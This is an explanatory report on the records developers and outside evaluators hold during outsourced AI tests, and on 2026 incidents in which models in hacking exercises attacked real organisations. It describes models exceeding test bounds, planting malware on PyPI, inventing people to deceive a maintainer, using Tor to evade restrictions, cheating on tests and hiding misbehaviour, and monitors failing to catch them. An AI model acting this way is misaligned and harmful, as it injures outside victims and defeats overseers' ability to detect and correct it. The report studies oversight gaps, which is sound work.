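# What AI developers can see when outsiders test their models

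## How an outsourced test works and which records each side holds

A test of an AI model is outsourced when an organisation other than the model's developer runs it or builds the computing environment for it. The developer is the company that built the model, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Meta, and it normally runs the model on its own servers. The outside organisation is the evaluator. Some evaluators are private. METR estimates how long a task AI systems can complete unaided, Apollo Research looks for deceptive behaviour, and Irregular, a security company, builds simulated networks for models to attack. Others are government bodies, such as the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Much of their work concerns dangerous abilities, for instance in hacking or biology, and takes place before the public can use the model.

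Developers use outside testers partly to check themselves. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) presents independent assessment as a protection against blind spots and against a company's tendency to confirm what it already believes. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) gives a more practical reason: outside partners supply more varied test environments than the company could build alone. Regulation also encourages outside testing. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI expects companies that sign it to give outside evaluators "appropriate" access. It does not specify what that means in practice, as Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) point out in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*.

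Some outside assessments do not involve an outside test. For gpt-oss, a model that anyone can download, OpenAI asked outsiders to review its methods and results, because the experiments needed equipment and skills that are rare outside the large laboratories. When an outside evaluator does run a test, the evaluator and the developer each hold only some of the records.

### One run, step by step

Hacking tests show the flow of data best because so much of the activity happens away from the developer's servers. These tests are usually capture-the-flag exercises, in which the evaluator hides a piece of text, the flag, on a target machine, and the model has to break in and retrieve it.

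If the evaluator runs the exercise on its own machines while the model stays with the developer, the evaluator needs a sandbox and a harness. The sandbox is an isolated computing environment that contains the target and a machine for the model to work from. The harness is the software that passes prompts to the model and carries out the actions specified in its output. According to AISI's *The Inspect Sandboxing Toolkit*, the institute's open-source testing framework, Inspect, sits outside the sandbox and sends commands into it. AISI has helped METR, Apollo Research and CAISI adopt the same sandboxing tools, so the arrangement is common.

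The run begins when the harness sends a prompt to the developer's API, the interface through which outside programs call the model. The prompt describes a fictional scenario and the goal, and often gives the target's addresses. The harness saves a copy of the prompt in its own log. The developer's servers receive the same text and can store it too.

On those servers the model produces written reasoning and then an output. In a hacking test the output is usually a requested action, such as a command that scans the network for open ports. If the developer has left its cyber safeguards (filters that block hacking-related requests) on, they check the text at this point and may raise an alert. The reasoning, output and alerts all originate with the developer. The harness receives the output, but it receives the reasoning only if the developer agrees. METR and Apollo Research have had access to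 reasoning in their tests of OpenAI models since GPT-5, according to OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026).

Next the harness passes the command to a machine in the sandbox, which runs it. The command may start programs, change files or open connections to other machines. Machine logs can record the programs and files, and a network log can record which outside addresses the machine contacted and when. The developer's servers take no part in this step.

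The model and its developer learn what a command did only from the text it printed, which the harness collects and sends to the model as part of the next prompt. If a command contacts twenty addresses and then prints "done", the developer's copy contains the command and the word "done". The twenty addresses appear only in the network log.

This loop repeats until the model finds the flag or runs out of time. Anthropic later examined seven hacking runs that each took roughly 10 to 34 hours of active work, and one of them reached 1,881 actions. Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* describes a typical job before a model's release as at least thousands of simulations, with results due in about 48 to 72 hours.

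A transcript is the record of one run, including its prompts, reasoning, requested actions and results. Both sides can have a copy, and the two copies may differ. By default, Inspect writes its log to a folder on the machine that runs the test, according to AISI's *Log Files*. It saves the raw request and response only for the first few calls to each model and for calls that fail, unless the evaluator asks for more. With few exceptions, it also saves the identifiers that the developer's servers attach to each request and response. An evaluator that finds something odd can use these identifiers to point the developer to the exact exchange, if the developer still has it.

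| Record | Developer | Evaluator |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts, including results that the harness sends back | Yes, unless it has agreed not to keep them | Yes |
| Written reasoning | Yes, with the same exception | Only if the developer releases it |
| Outputs and requested actions | Yes, with the same exception | Yes |
| Filter alerts | Yes, if the filters are on | Usually only the refusal that follows |
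| Request identifiers | Yes | Yes |
| Machine logs from the sandbox | No, apart from text that a command prints | Yes, if it collects them |
| Network log | No, unless the evaluator shares it | Yes, if it collects one |
| Sandbox settings | Only what the evaluator tells it | Yes |

Evaluators cannot always share the records they hold. The contract excerpts that OpenAI has published treat the outputs of unreleased models as the company's confidential information and require the evaluator to get written approval before publishing anything based on them. Evaluators also restrict access internally. METR (2026) lets its researchers view transcripts only from models they are authorised to use.

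### Why developers switch off cyber safeguards

The row for filter alerts is often intentionally empty in hacking tests. Anthropic's released models come with classifiers, small automated systems that check inputs and outputs in real time and block prohibited activity such as writing malware. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) explains that evaluators of hacking ability work with these safeguards reduced, because otherwise they could not measure the ability accurately. A model that refuses half its tasks gets a low score whether or not it could have done them. That score would reflect the filter's effect and be little help in judging what happens when an attacker gets round the filter.

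Whether to leave the safeguards on depends on the claim being tested. An evaluator testing how well the filters work has to leave at least some of them on. OpenAI has had hacking and biology evaluators test models with and without safeguards, which shows both how well the safeguards work and what the models can do without them.

Switching off a filter leaves the model itself unchanged, so the model may still have its ordinary safety training and may still decline requests. Developers sometimes supply a "helpful-only" version, which they have trained to answer any request, however harmful. In the hacking runs that Anthropic disclosed in July 2026, in which models broke into real systems during tests, the filters were off but the safety training was in place.

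Switching off a filter also removes the alerts it would have produced. In those runs, Anthropic had switched off both the classifiers and the monitoring it normally uses against misuse. A developer could instead set the filter to log what it would have blocked without blocking anything, but it would probably log nearly everything. According to Irregular, existing monitoring tools and most classifiers flag the attacks that the exercise calls for along with any on targets that are out of bounds. A monitor for this kind of test needs information about which targets are in bounds, which a general filter against hacking doesn't have.

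### Four ways of not seeing

When a model does something harmful in an outsourced test and the developer fails to notice, there are four possible reasons, each with a different remedy: nobody kept a record, the developer isn't allowed to read the record, the developer is allowed to read it but nobody does, or somebody reads it but it lacks the relevant fact.

The clearest example of a missing record is zero data retention, an agreement under which the developer does not keep the inputs and outputs that pass through its servers. In *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026), OpenAI promises eligible customers that it discards prompts and responses after processing and that its staff cannot review them, with an exception for suspected images of child sexual abuse. OpenAI has extended the arrangement to evaluators "where needed", and METR (2026) mentions public models with zero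 data retention among the kinds of access it manages.

The developer still gets some information under this arrangement, because automated checks examine each request as it passes and can return a limited signal about the type of activity. But a check on single requests can miss a pattern that builds up over a long run, such as OpenAI's example of an agent that keeps acting after someone has told it to stop. In August 2026 OpenAI previewed a system that looks across related requests while the content stays in the customer's storage, or in OpenAI's storage under keys the customer controls. OpenAI's staff would see an alert's category and severity but none of the text. A hacking test that combines today's zero data retention with disabled filters would leave the developer with very little information.

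Records can also be missing because nobody thought to collect them. Casar (2026), a member of the US Congress, asked Anthropic whether anyone had collected network logs from the environments in its July disclosure and who was responsible for reviewing them. He was repeating the question because the company's first reply had not addressed it.

The evaluator's network log is the typical record that the developer cannot access. For example, AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes how the institute's security monitoring detected unusual traffic leaving a test machine during one of its own tests in July 2026. Access is limited partly because both sides have legitimate reasons for secrecy. *Position* (2025), a paper on outside evaluation of proprietary systems, uses the term "mutual privacy problem" for when each party needs information that the other wants to keep private. Irregular now wants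 companies to agree before a test on how they will share transcripts and other evidence if something goes wrong.

Outsiders cannot always tell which of these reasons applied. In late July and early August, OpenAI learned from Irregular and AISI that its models had acted outside the bounds of two tests (OpenAI, 2026). The company did not say whether it had stored its own transcripts of those runs, so either it had none to read or nobody read them in time.

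Anthropic had the transcripts behind its July disclosure all along. It says that it watched some high-risk tests in real time, but generally ran automated reviews on a sample of transcripts afterwards. Irregular defends such gaps by saying that the logs of a hacking test consist almost entirely of suspicious activity, and that the incidents occurred in fewer than 1 in 10,000 advanced simulations, usually hundreds of turns into the run. Justin Elze of the security firm TrustedSec was unimpressed, and in The Record's *Irregular faces criticism over ‘spin’ in AI hacking postmortem* he calls this "essentially the job they're supposed to be performing".

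Irregular's point applies more to transcripts, where telling a permitted attack from a forbidden one takes judgement, than to network logs. If a sandbox is supposed to be offline, any successful connection to the outside is a fault, and a reviewer can spot it without judging whether an attack was permitted. Spotting faults is harder when the evaluator has deliberately allowed internet access, because the log then contains a lot of legitimate traffic.

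Evaluators also overlook their own records. In March 2026 a thief used a stolen METR key to get roughly $600,000 worth of model access over three weeks. METR explains that its staff were accustomed to heavy usage and spurious error messages, and that its dashboard showed only some users the data on requests that had hit a usage limit. The key gave access only to public models and the theft was unrelated to any test, but a harmful run could go unnoticed in much the same way.

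In the remaining case, somebody reads the record, but it lacks the decisive fact. The transcripts in Anthropic's disclosure, for example, did not show whether the sandbox was really offline. According to the prompt, there was no internet access, and one of the models, Claude Mythos 5, repeatedly wrote in its reasoning that it was in a simulation. Both statements were wrong, and a reader who trusted them would have seen a successful exercise. Anthropic later tried an automated monitor that reads the model's reasoning. Anthropic reports that this monitor would have missed the run because the monitor also accepted the reasoning as true.

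The transcript contained clues. When the researchers showed separate copies of the same model each result from the sandbox without the preceding context, the copies judged that 79% of the results probably came from real systems. A reader who knew to doubt the prompt could therefore have inferred from the transcript that the systems were real, but a network log would have come closer to settling the question. The sandbox's settings might also have settled it, but they are weaker evidence than they seem because people can misread their own configuration. According to Anthropic, neither it nor Irregular knew that the machines were online.

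### When the work is divided differently

All this assumes that the evaluator runs the test and the developer runs the model. In many tests, however, the evaluator only supplies the environment, and the developer writes the prompt, operates the harness and collects the results. The developer then has the full transcript, including the reasoning, and can read it without anyone's permission. The remaining risks are that nobody reads the transcript or that it doesn't show how the sandbox was set up.

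The network log can go unchecked if the developer assumes that whoever built the environment is watching its connections, while the builder assumes that whoever runs the test is watching the run. Anthropic attributes the open connection in its tests to a misunderstanding with Irregular, and concedes that both could have reviewed transcripts or network logs more thoroughly. Irregular has since proposed that the parties document each exercise's setup and assumptions together. Irregular also provided environments for OpenAI's tests, but OpenAI says Irregular ran those tests itself. Calling both arrangements "third-party testing" hides the difference in who ran the tests, which matters most for working out who could have seen which records.

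In the opposite case, the evaluator holds a copy of the model. This is routine for models that anyone can download. AISI's framework can call a developer's API or run such a model on local hardware with the same harness. In a local run, the evaluator's machines produce the reasoning and outputs, and the developer's column in the table is blank. The developer can't filter what the evaluator sees or cut off a run from its own server. The evaluator gets the reasoning without asking for it, along with the model's internal calculations.

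Developers of closed models have good reason not to give evaluators a copy of the model, since a thief could steal that copy. Charnock and colleagues distinguish black-box access, where the evaluator sends queries and reads outputs, from grey-box access, which adds some view of the model's internals, and white-box access, which opens all of them and allows further training. Handing over a copy is less necessary for the deeper levels than it sounds, because some of the tools can work through an API. The evaluator can then study the internals while the model stays on the developer's servers, and the developer can still see the prompts and outputs.

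## The 2026 incidents and how long they went unnoticed

On July 21, 2026, OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had broken out of an isolated test environment through a previously unknown software flaw and then entered the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. Two days later, Anthropic began searching the transcripts of its own hacking tests for similar incidents. It found suspicious transcripts the same day and stopped all its hacking tests. By July 24, it had identified three incidents in which its Claude models had entered the systems of real organisations, the earliest in April.

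More cases came to light over the following weeks. AISI caught models from two developers acting against real people and organisations during one of its tests. Irregular reported a break-in by OpenAI's models, and Anthropic found a fourth incident, from January, which it had missed in its first search. The detection delay, the time between a harmful action and someone responsible recognising it, ranged from a few days at AISI to at least six months for the January incident.

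### Four incidents in one partner's environments

All four of Anthropic's incidents happened in capture-the-flag exercises that the same partner had built, and Anthropic names Irregular as the partner for the first three. In every prompt, Anthropic mistakenly told the model that it was offline, and did not limit where it could look for the flag. A model that failed to reach its fictional target could therefore search for the flag anywhere on the internet.

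In the January incident, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into third parties' systems after it was unable to abort its task. Anthropic has studied this one less closely than the others, and its preliminary view is that the incident was no more severe.

According to Anthropic's July account, Claude Opus 4.7 did the most damage. In one exercise, Irregular had given the fictional company a name that matched a real website's address. In four runs the model had trouble reaching the simulated company, found the real one online and attacked that instead. It took credentials and got into a database containing several hundred rows of live data. Anthropic added in September that the model had downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records. In all four runs the model eventually wrote in its reasoning that the company was real, but it never stopped for that reason.

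In another exercise, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package on PyPI, the public registry from which programmers install most Python software. The package was available for about an hour, and 15 real systems installed and ran it. One of them was a scanner at a security company, and the model used credentials from the scanner to get further into that company's systems. PyPI's security systems removed the package automatically, but the removal did not reveal that an AI test had produced it. Anthropic found out what its model had done only when it searched the transcripts.

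In the third July incident, an internal research model failed to reach its fictional target, then scanned roughly 9,000 others and broke into one company's internet-facing application. It stopped late in the run, after concluding that the system was real.

Claude broke in by simple means, using weak passwords and access points that required no login rather than complex vulnerabilities. Even so, neither of the two victims that Anthropic had managed to reach by July 30 had noticed the intrusion. Developers and evaluators evidently can't count on victims to alert them.

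### Who held the records, and who was looking

Once Anthropic began searching the transcripts it held, it found the three incidents in about a day. Anthropic conceded that both companies could have reviewed network logs more thoroughly, which implies that some logs existed, but it did not say who had kept them or which environments they covered.

Accounts of the fault also differ. Fortune (2026) attributes the misconfiguration to Irregular, while Anthropic describes a misunderstanding and says it is approaching the fixes "as if the responsibility were ours alone". The break-in by OpenAI's models gives some support to Fortune's version. OpenAI says its models were also told they were offline and also reached the internet because of a misconfiguration in an Irregular environment. Irregular ran those tests itself, so a misunderstanding with Anthropic could hardly have been the whole cause. However,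 Anthropic concedes that it could have checked the connection before starting its own runs.

OpenAI's case also resembles the one involving Opus 4.7. A fictional target again shared its name with a real website, and the model exploited a basic weakness in the site, then used credentials it had found to operate the site. The two companies may have used the same exercise, though neither account establishes that.

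Anthropic was expanding its monitoring when its own incidents happened. In early April it began a company-wide effort to strengthen its security, and it moved roughly 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work. It was also building up its monitoring of the AI agents its staff use. In its August 31 review, Anthropic admits that the effort overlooked evaluations, "and third-party evaluations above all". The earliest of the three July incidents dates from April, the month the effort began.

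Anthropic does not give the size of the transcript samples that it reviewed after most tests, but a small sample would probably have missed the three July incidents. They came from six of the 141,006 runs that Anthropic searched, or about one in 23,500, which fits the rate that Irregular gave. If a reviewer had read a random 1% of those runs, the chance of seeing at least one of the six would have been about 6%. With a 10% sample it would have been about 47%, and the reviewer would still have had to recognise the run as a real attack.

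### What the first search missed

The 141,006 runs were those in which Anthropic thought Claude could have obtained internet access. To assemble and search them quickly, the company used an "agentic search", in which an AI agent looks for the relevant records rather than checking every record by a fixed rule. The search missed a set of transcripts from environments that also had internet access, and the January incident was in that set.

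Anthropic found the missing set in August, while gathering transcripts that METR had requested for an independent review and had not yet started reading. The agreement the two organisations later signed gives METR access to transcripts from outside the period of the incidents and lets Anthropic's employees share confidential information with METR. It runs for eight weeks, and the parties can extend it.

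After finding the January case, Anthropic widened the search to roughly 481 million transcripts, more than 3,000 times as many as before. These included all transcripts from its Frontier Red Team, which probes its models for dangerous abilities, along with those from many tests unrelated to hacking. They also included records from reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model practises tasks and receives rewards for success.

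In the new search, Anthropic first scanned all the transcripts for signs of internet access, such as public network addresses and web addresses. This flagged 9.2 million transcripts, just under 2% of the total, which Claude then reviewed. The search found the four known incidents again and no others "of similar or worse severity".

Finding the known cases again is reasonable evidence that the method works on similar incidents, but weaker evidence that it works on other kinds. For example, the first stage could have missed a run in which a program contacted an outside machine without printing an address. Anthropic's wording also does not rule out milder cases. In a separate review of recent internal tests, the company found that models had used various sandbox misconfigurations, though without compromising any system outside the sandbox.

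Anthropic's interpretation of the transcripts from the first search was also weak. In July it judged the incidents to be closer to an operational failure than to a failure of alignment, in which a model does not act as its developer intends, because the models appeared to believe they were in a simulation. By September it had changed its mind, and it wrote that it should not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs based solely on what Claude said it believed.

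The change of view came partly from resampling experiments, in which researchers restart a model from a chosen point in a transcript, sometimes after editing the evidence it sees, and check whether it acts differently. When they made it clearer to Mythos 5 that it was on the real internet, the model acknowledged possible harm more often but behaved much as before. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Opus 4.7 was easier to deter and attacked much less often when the researchers added clues that nobody had authorised the attack.

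The internal research model went on attacking in most of the reruns, so its original decision to stop may have been luck. In July, Anthropic had cited that decision as a ground for "cautious optimism". Across the incidents, Anthropic now sees both biased reasoning, in which a model interprets the evidence in whatever way allows it to continue, and recklessness in pursuit of a narrow task.

Anthropic took about a day to find the break-ins and about six more weeks to publish a considered judgement of what kind of failure they were. Its pre-release checks had not revealed misbehaviour this severe. In a simulated version of a misconfigured exercise, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action roughly 80% of the time, and two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1, still did so roughly 30% of the time. Anthropic cautions that results from a simulation may not carry over to real systems.

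### The AISI test

AISI began its test on July 25, the day after Anthropic had identified its three incidents. To compare two cyber ranges, which are simulated networks for hacking exercises, the institute ran seven models on them a total of 122 times. It deliberately gave the models internet access so that they could download tools and work under the same conditions as a human attacker, and it switched off the developers' filters. According to OpenAI, the prompt listed the networks the models were allowed to attack and several systems that were off limits. It did not specify what the models were allowed to do on the open internet.

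AISI later counted 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of the runs. Mythos 5 took 17 of them, in 9 of its 43 runs, or about one in five. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, both in one of its 35 runs.

These rates are far higher than the one in 23,500 from Anthropic's search, but they measure something different. AISI counted actions outside the intended scope whether or not they succeeded, and every model in its test had an open connection. In some runs, a faulty prompt also led the model to conclude that the task had no permitted solution. The faulty prompt can't fully explain the rates, because in other runs a model went out of bounds despite having the instructions it needed to solve the task as intended.

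In the most serious case, a Mythos 5 agent tried to get malicious code into an open-source project on GitHub, a website where programmers share and review code. It invented several people and used them to press the project's maintainer to accept the code. The maintainer refused. AISI has found no resulting real-world harm, though it says that in several cases harm was narrowly avoided and that this depended on someone being vigilant.

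While the agent was still working, a stranger, whom SC Media identifies as Sinan Can Demir, warned the maintainer that the proposed change contained malware. The agent denied it and then used a second account to vouch for the code. Willison (2026), a link post about AISI's technical report, reproduces a timeline of the episode that extends to 34.5 hours and marks the public warning.

The agent replied to Demir, so its run was still going when he spoke up. AISI ended every run within about an hour of its own alert, so Demir must have recognised the malware either before the alert or within about an hour after it. Given how much the agent did in response, he much more likely recognised it before the alert. But he raised the matter with the maintainer, and AISI discovered the attack by a different route.

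That route was the institute's general security monitoring. On the morning of July 28, it flagged data leaving a test machine through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. The agent had been using Tor to get around restrictions on GitHub. The team running the test began reviewing the agent's activity within minutes and soon found the malicious code. Within about an hour of the alert, AISI had stopped all the runs and isolated the machines involved.

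Three days is short compared with Anthropic's delays, but AISI had some luck because Tor traffic stands out. If the agent had done the same things over an ordinary connection, it would have looked much more like an agent downloading its tools, which AISI had allowed. AISI acknowledges that it had no monitoring designed to watch the test as it ran, and that such monitoring could have flagged or blocked the behaviour sooner.

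Willison was most surprised that AISI had put no network restrictions on the agents. With the filters off as well, he found it "entirely unsurprising" that they attacked real targets. AISI replies in effect that these settings had been common practice and that it had judged the risk acceptable for earlier models. It concedes that it did not revisit that judgement quickly enough as the models improved. The institute already used fine-grained network controls in all its other evaluations, which makes the concession more significant.

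By early August, AISI had gone on to scan around 40,000 past transcripts, containing close to four million messages, for similar behaviour it might have overlooked, according to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*.

### What the developers knew, and when

AISI told OpenAI about the incident on August 3, six days after the alert and nine days after the test began. OpenAI's description of what its model did relies on AISI's findings throughout and doesn't suggest that the company had noticed anything itself. OpenAI's filters were off, so they could not have raised an alert, and the traffic that revealed the agent's behavior came from AISI's machines.

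It is less clear when Anthropic found out. Its August 31 account mentions no date earlier than AISI's public report of August 4. A post from that day, apparently by Anthropic and reproduced in TraeAI (2026), describes reading the model's reasoning and running the company's own analyses as work still to come. In September, Anthropic was still planning its assessment of those transcripts.

One episode in the AISI test would have been hard for either developer to reconstruct alone. A Mythos 5 agent deliberately left its GitHub credentials in public for other agents on the exercise to use. GPT-5.6 Sol then used an access token that, in OpenAI's words, "another lab's agent" had left publicly accessible. Since only these two models took unsanctioned actions, the other agent was almost certainly Mythos 5. Only AISI had information about both actions. At best, Anthropic's records could have shown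 an agent giving credentials away, and OpenAI's could have shown an agent finding some.

What the developers knew was also slow to reach other organisations. By July 24 Anthropic knew that Mythos 5 had published malicious software during a test, and had already stopped its own hacking tests. AISI started its runs with the same model the next day. Anthropic notified Irregular and the affected organisations on Monday, July 27, and published its findings on July 30. Its account mentions no warning to other evaluators in between. By the time Anthropic published, AISI had found an incident of its own and shut the test down.

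Irregular told OpenAI on July 29 about the break-in by OpenAI's models, two days after hearing from Anthropic. The timing suggests that Anthropic's notice prompted the check that uncovered OpenAI's case. If so, OpenAI's disclosure about Hugging Face indirectly led to the discovery, because it had prompted Anthropic to search its transcripts.

Meta and Google have also confirmed that their models entered real companies' systems during tests (CNN, August 2026; The Indian Express, September 2026). The published dates for the incidents at Irregular and AISI give the following delays, shown as a range where a source gives only the month.

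| Event | Discovery | Discoverer | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2026: an early Claude Opus 4.6 breaks into third parties' systems | August 2026 | Anthropic, while gathering transcripts for METR | Six to eight months |
| From April 2026: Claude Opus 4.7, Claude Mythos 5 and an internal research model enter the systems of three organisations | July 24, 2026 | Anthropic, in a search of past transcripts | 12 to 16 weeks for the earliest |
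| Date not given: OpenAI models break into a real website from an Irregular environment | By July 29, 2026 | Irregular | Unknown |
| July 25 to 28, 2026: Claude Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol act outside the bounds of AISI's test | July 28, 2026 | AISI's security team | Up to about three days, and six more before OpenAI heard |

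## The case for testing without the developer watching

Anthropic found its incidents by searching transcripts it had kept. A company that has signed the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI needs an outside evaluator's permission to keep such transcripts from the evaluator's test. The code treats unauthorised storage as a threat to the integrity of the test. Supporters of unwatched testing can give four reasons to limit what the developer sees: test questions can leak into training; a developer that sees results early can tune the model or prepare a rebuttal; government tests may contain classified material; and evaluators may avoid awkward tests if the developer is watching. These reasons justify different amounts of secrecy, and only some require the developer to keep no records.

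### What Appendix 3.5 forbids

Under Appendix 3.5 of the code's safety and security chapter, signatories promise not to undermine outside tests by "storing and/or analysing inputs and/or outputs" without the evaluator's "express permission". The quotations are from the text on the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* page.

The code is one voluntary way for companies to meet their duties under the EU's AI Act, and the chapter concerns only companies whose models pose what the Act calls systemic risk. The Act presumes that risk when training a model took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. The chairs who led the drafting assumed the chapter would apply to about 5 to 15 companies, though they warned hundreds of models could pass the threshold within a few years.

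Signatories must have independent outsiders test these models, unless a model is similar to, or safer than, one that has already been through the process, or the company searched early and found no qualified evaluator. Evaluators need adequate information security and must agree to protect any confidential company information they need to access. Together with the clause on storage, this means each side protects the other's secrets. To protect companies' secrets, METR gives every unreleased model an animal codename, which its staff use even with colleagues who know which model it is.

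The clause covers inputs and outputs, which are roughly what the developer's copy of a transcript contains, so it does not cover the evaluator's network log. It probably would not have applied to Anthropic's runs in Irregular's environments either, because Anthropic ran those tests itself and the clause protects tests that outsiders conduct.

A signatory needs the evaluator's permission to store text from a test, and also to analyse it. Under zero data retention, OpenAI doesn't store the text, but it still runs automated checks that count as analysis on a literal reading of the code. Under the code's recitals, commitments should be interpreted in light of their purpose, which is to assess and reduce systemic risk. A regulator might well accept a misuse filter that discards the text afterwards, though a cautious company would still ask the evaluator for permission.

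Appendix 3.5 does not define "express permission". In ordinary legal usage the phrase means permission that someone has stated, so silence would not be enough. A signed sentence in the testing agreement surely would be enough, but it is less clear whether accepting an API's standard terms counts. The wording does not require permission to be all or nothing, so an evaluator could allow the developer to store transcripts for 30 days, forbid anyone to read them before the evaluator's report is finished, and forbid training on them altogether.

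The clause thus sets a default that an evaluator can change, so it doesn't rule out logging. The default still matters because the developer has to ask to log. It also makes the code's incident-reporting duties a little harder to meet, since a company can't easily report incidents it has no record of.

### The terms in practice

Several developers were already promising not to store data from outside tests when the code was new. The Future of Life Institute (2025), a non-profit that grades AI companies on safety, compared the terms of eight developers. Google DeepMind, xAI and Z.ai answered that they neither log nor retain evaluators' inputs and outputs. Anthropic stated on its website that external evaluations ran with zero data retention. OpenAI offered zero retention on request, where technically feasible. The comparison has no entry on outside testing for Meta, DeepSeek or Alibaba.

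Companies gave somewhat looser answers in an earlier survey by the Future of Life Institute (2025). One said it would ask evaluators whether it could retain relevant records, which is close to what the code requires. Another, in wording that matches OpenAI's, said zero retention is not always possible when testing new models before release.

These are all companies' descriptions of their own practices, and an evaluator can't see from outside whether a server has deleted a prompt. Zero retention also doesn't always mean that the developer never sees the material. Google DeepMind's evaluators hand over their analyses and raw data when they finish, and the company's own experts then review the model's outputs and rate how harmful they are.

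In 2026 the terms for the most capable models became less favourable to evaluators who don't want their data stored. Anthropic's *Covered Models* sets a default data retention period of at least 30 days for Claude Mythos 5, Claude Fable 5 and their successors, on the grounds that some misuse is detectable only across many requests. Some business customers can temporarily get zero retention for the Fable models. The policy does not mention evaluators, so it is unclear whether the terms Anthropic described in 2025 still apply to tests of these models. If an evaluator tests one of them under Appendix 3.5, a signatory needs the evaluator's permission to retain data and can't rely on its general policy for customers.

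Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) contrasts Anthropic's rule with the monitoring OpenAI previewed in August, which leaves zero retention in place, at least for businesses. But OpenAI reserves the right to make particular models ineligible, so an evaluator that depends on zero retention would do well to get it into a contract.

Evaluators have begun to write their own terms. The AI Evaluator Forum, a network of independent evaluation organisations, has a standard called AEF-1. METR contributed to it, according to METR's *Careers* page. SecureBio, which tests models for biological risks and helped write the standard, groups the requirements under five aims: sufficient access, few conflicts of interest, control over the analysis, transparent methods and protection of sensitive information. Under AEF-1, a developer may ask an evaluator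 to remove confidential business information from a report, but may not remove a result because it is unfavourable.

SecureBio's account of AEF-1 does not ban developers from storing test material. The additional rules that SecureBio sets for itself don't either, although several of them restrict what developers may do with the material. SecureBio is mainly concerned with who controls the test and its conclusions, and it evidently thinks it can protect both without requiring the developer to delete everything.

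METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026 under a standard non-disclosure agreement. It used OpenAI's API, so its prompts passed through OpenAI's servers. METR (2026) similarly describes its access and OpenAI's right to review its post about the test in some detail, but lists no terms on retention.

### Test questions that leak into training

A test measures ability only if the model has not already seen the questions. If a developer stores an evaluator's prompts, some may end up in the training data for its next model, and a high score may then reflect memory. A developer could also make a model score too low on a biology test, and so look safe, by training it to refuse those exact questions while it still answers similar ones. Both can happen without bad faith, because an engineer who assembles training data from stored usage may not know which conversations came from a test.

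Evaluators try to detect leaks by keeping some questions private. SecureBio has "holdout" sets of tasks that it shares with no outside organisation, and it regularly compares models' scores on them with scores on its other tasks. If a model does much better on the tasks that others have seen, it has probably seen them too. But running a holdout set through a developer's API sends the questions to the developer's servers, and the set then stays private only if the developer leaves them alone. A leaked holdout set would no longer reveal other leaks, which is the best argument for extending protection to storage.

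The answers can also reach the developer. METR found that GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any public model it had tested with the same basic harness. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code containing the expected answer. In another, it used its intermediate submissions to reveal information about hidden checks. If the harness returns such material to the model, the developer's copy of the transcript will contain it. Evaluators therefore can't assume that keeping an answer key out of the prompts keeps it from the developer.

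The evidence from evaluators on how often stored test prompts contaminate later models consists mostly of the precautions they take. In July 2026 the US standards institute NIST launched a testing programme whose benefits, according to ANSI (2026), include keeping evaluation data out of every model's training set. SecureBio puts canary strings, which are distinctive, searchable pieces of text, into its tests and checks whether tasks have leaked into the public domain. These precautions show that evaluators take the danger seriously, but not how much of it comes from developers' logs. Test material can also reach training data through publication. METR eventually publishes much of its own work on methods and tasks, and deleting a developer's logs doesn't protect a task that is on the internet.

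Models' apparent awareness of being tested is also weak evidence of a leak. METR observed that GPT-5.6 Sol reasoned a lot about its test environment. But a model can recognise the general style of a test without having trained on that test. It can also mistakenly conclude that it is being tested, as Claude Mythos 5 did when it took real systems for a simulation.

A ban on training deals with this problem more directly than a ban on storage. SecureBio forbids companies from training on any part of its evaluations. Companies already treat storage and training separately when handling customer data. According to Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security, Data Retention*, Anthropic does not train on the data it retains under its 30-day rule, and it logs human access to that data.

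A defender of deletion can reply that a ban on training has to hold for as long as the data exists, through changes of staff and policy, whereas deleted data can't enter a training set by mistake. That is a fair point, but the evaluator has to trust the developer either way. Canary strings help a little with the ban on training, because a model that can reproduce one has probably trained on the test, but they don't help if the developer strips them out.

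On balance, the risk of leaks justifies a limit on use, plus early deletion for small holdout sets that would be expensive to replace. It doesn't justify a ban on all storage of ordinary test runs.

### Developers that see the results early

Outsiders often test a model before its release, while it is still changing. According to the Future of Life Institute's comparison, OpenAI gave outside assessors early versions of GPT-5 as well as the final candidates. Outside testers also gave Anthropic summaries of their initial findings on Claude Sonnet 4.5 so that the company could reproduce them and compare them with its own. A developer that can read transcripts as they arrive could train away the particular behaviour an evaluator is looking for. The final version would then pass the test, perhaps with the underlying problem still there.

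Developers are supposed to fix what testers find. Scale AI, which has developed tests with the US government's AI institute, presents the chance to improve a model before release as a benefit of early testing. The objection to developers changing a model after seeing the results therefore applies only when they fit the model to the test and leave the flaw in place. An outsider may find it hard to tell this from a real fix.

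METR reported that GPT-5.6 Sol cheated and concealed misbehaviour fairly openly, and was somewhat reassured that OpenAI had noticed and reported this. METR might become more worried if future models showed far fewer such tendencies, because they could have learned to avoid detection. It also credits OpenAI for not training against the model's written reasoning, since doing so could have taught the model to hide its intentions. METR does not allege that any developer has used an outside evaluator's transcripts to train a model in ways that teach it to hide misbehaviour, but the worry is plausible, and a developer with a full record of a test would have what it needed to do so.

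The fear of an early rebuttal has less to do with storage, because evaluators commonly show developers their findings before publishing them. A developer with a draft of the report can prepare its reply even if it has kept none of the prompts. OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to review and approve METR's post about GPT-5.6 Sol. METR says it understood the review as a check for confidential information and did not change its conclusions or tone, but it acknowledges that OpenAI had the legal right to block conclusions that depended on non-public information. SecureBio also sends developers its reports in advance.

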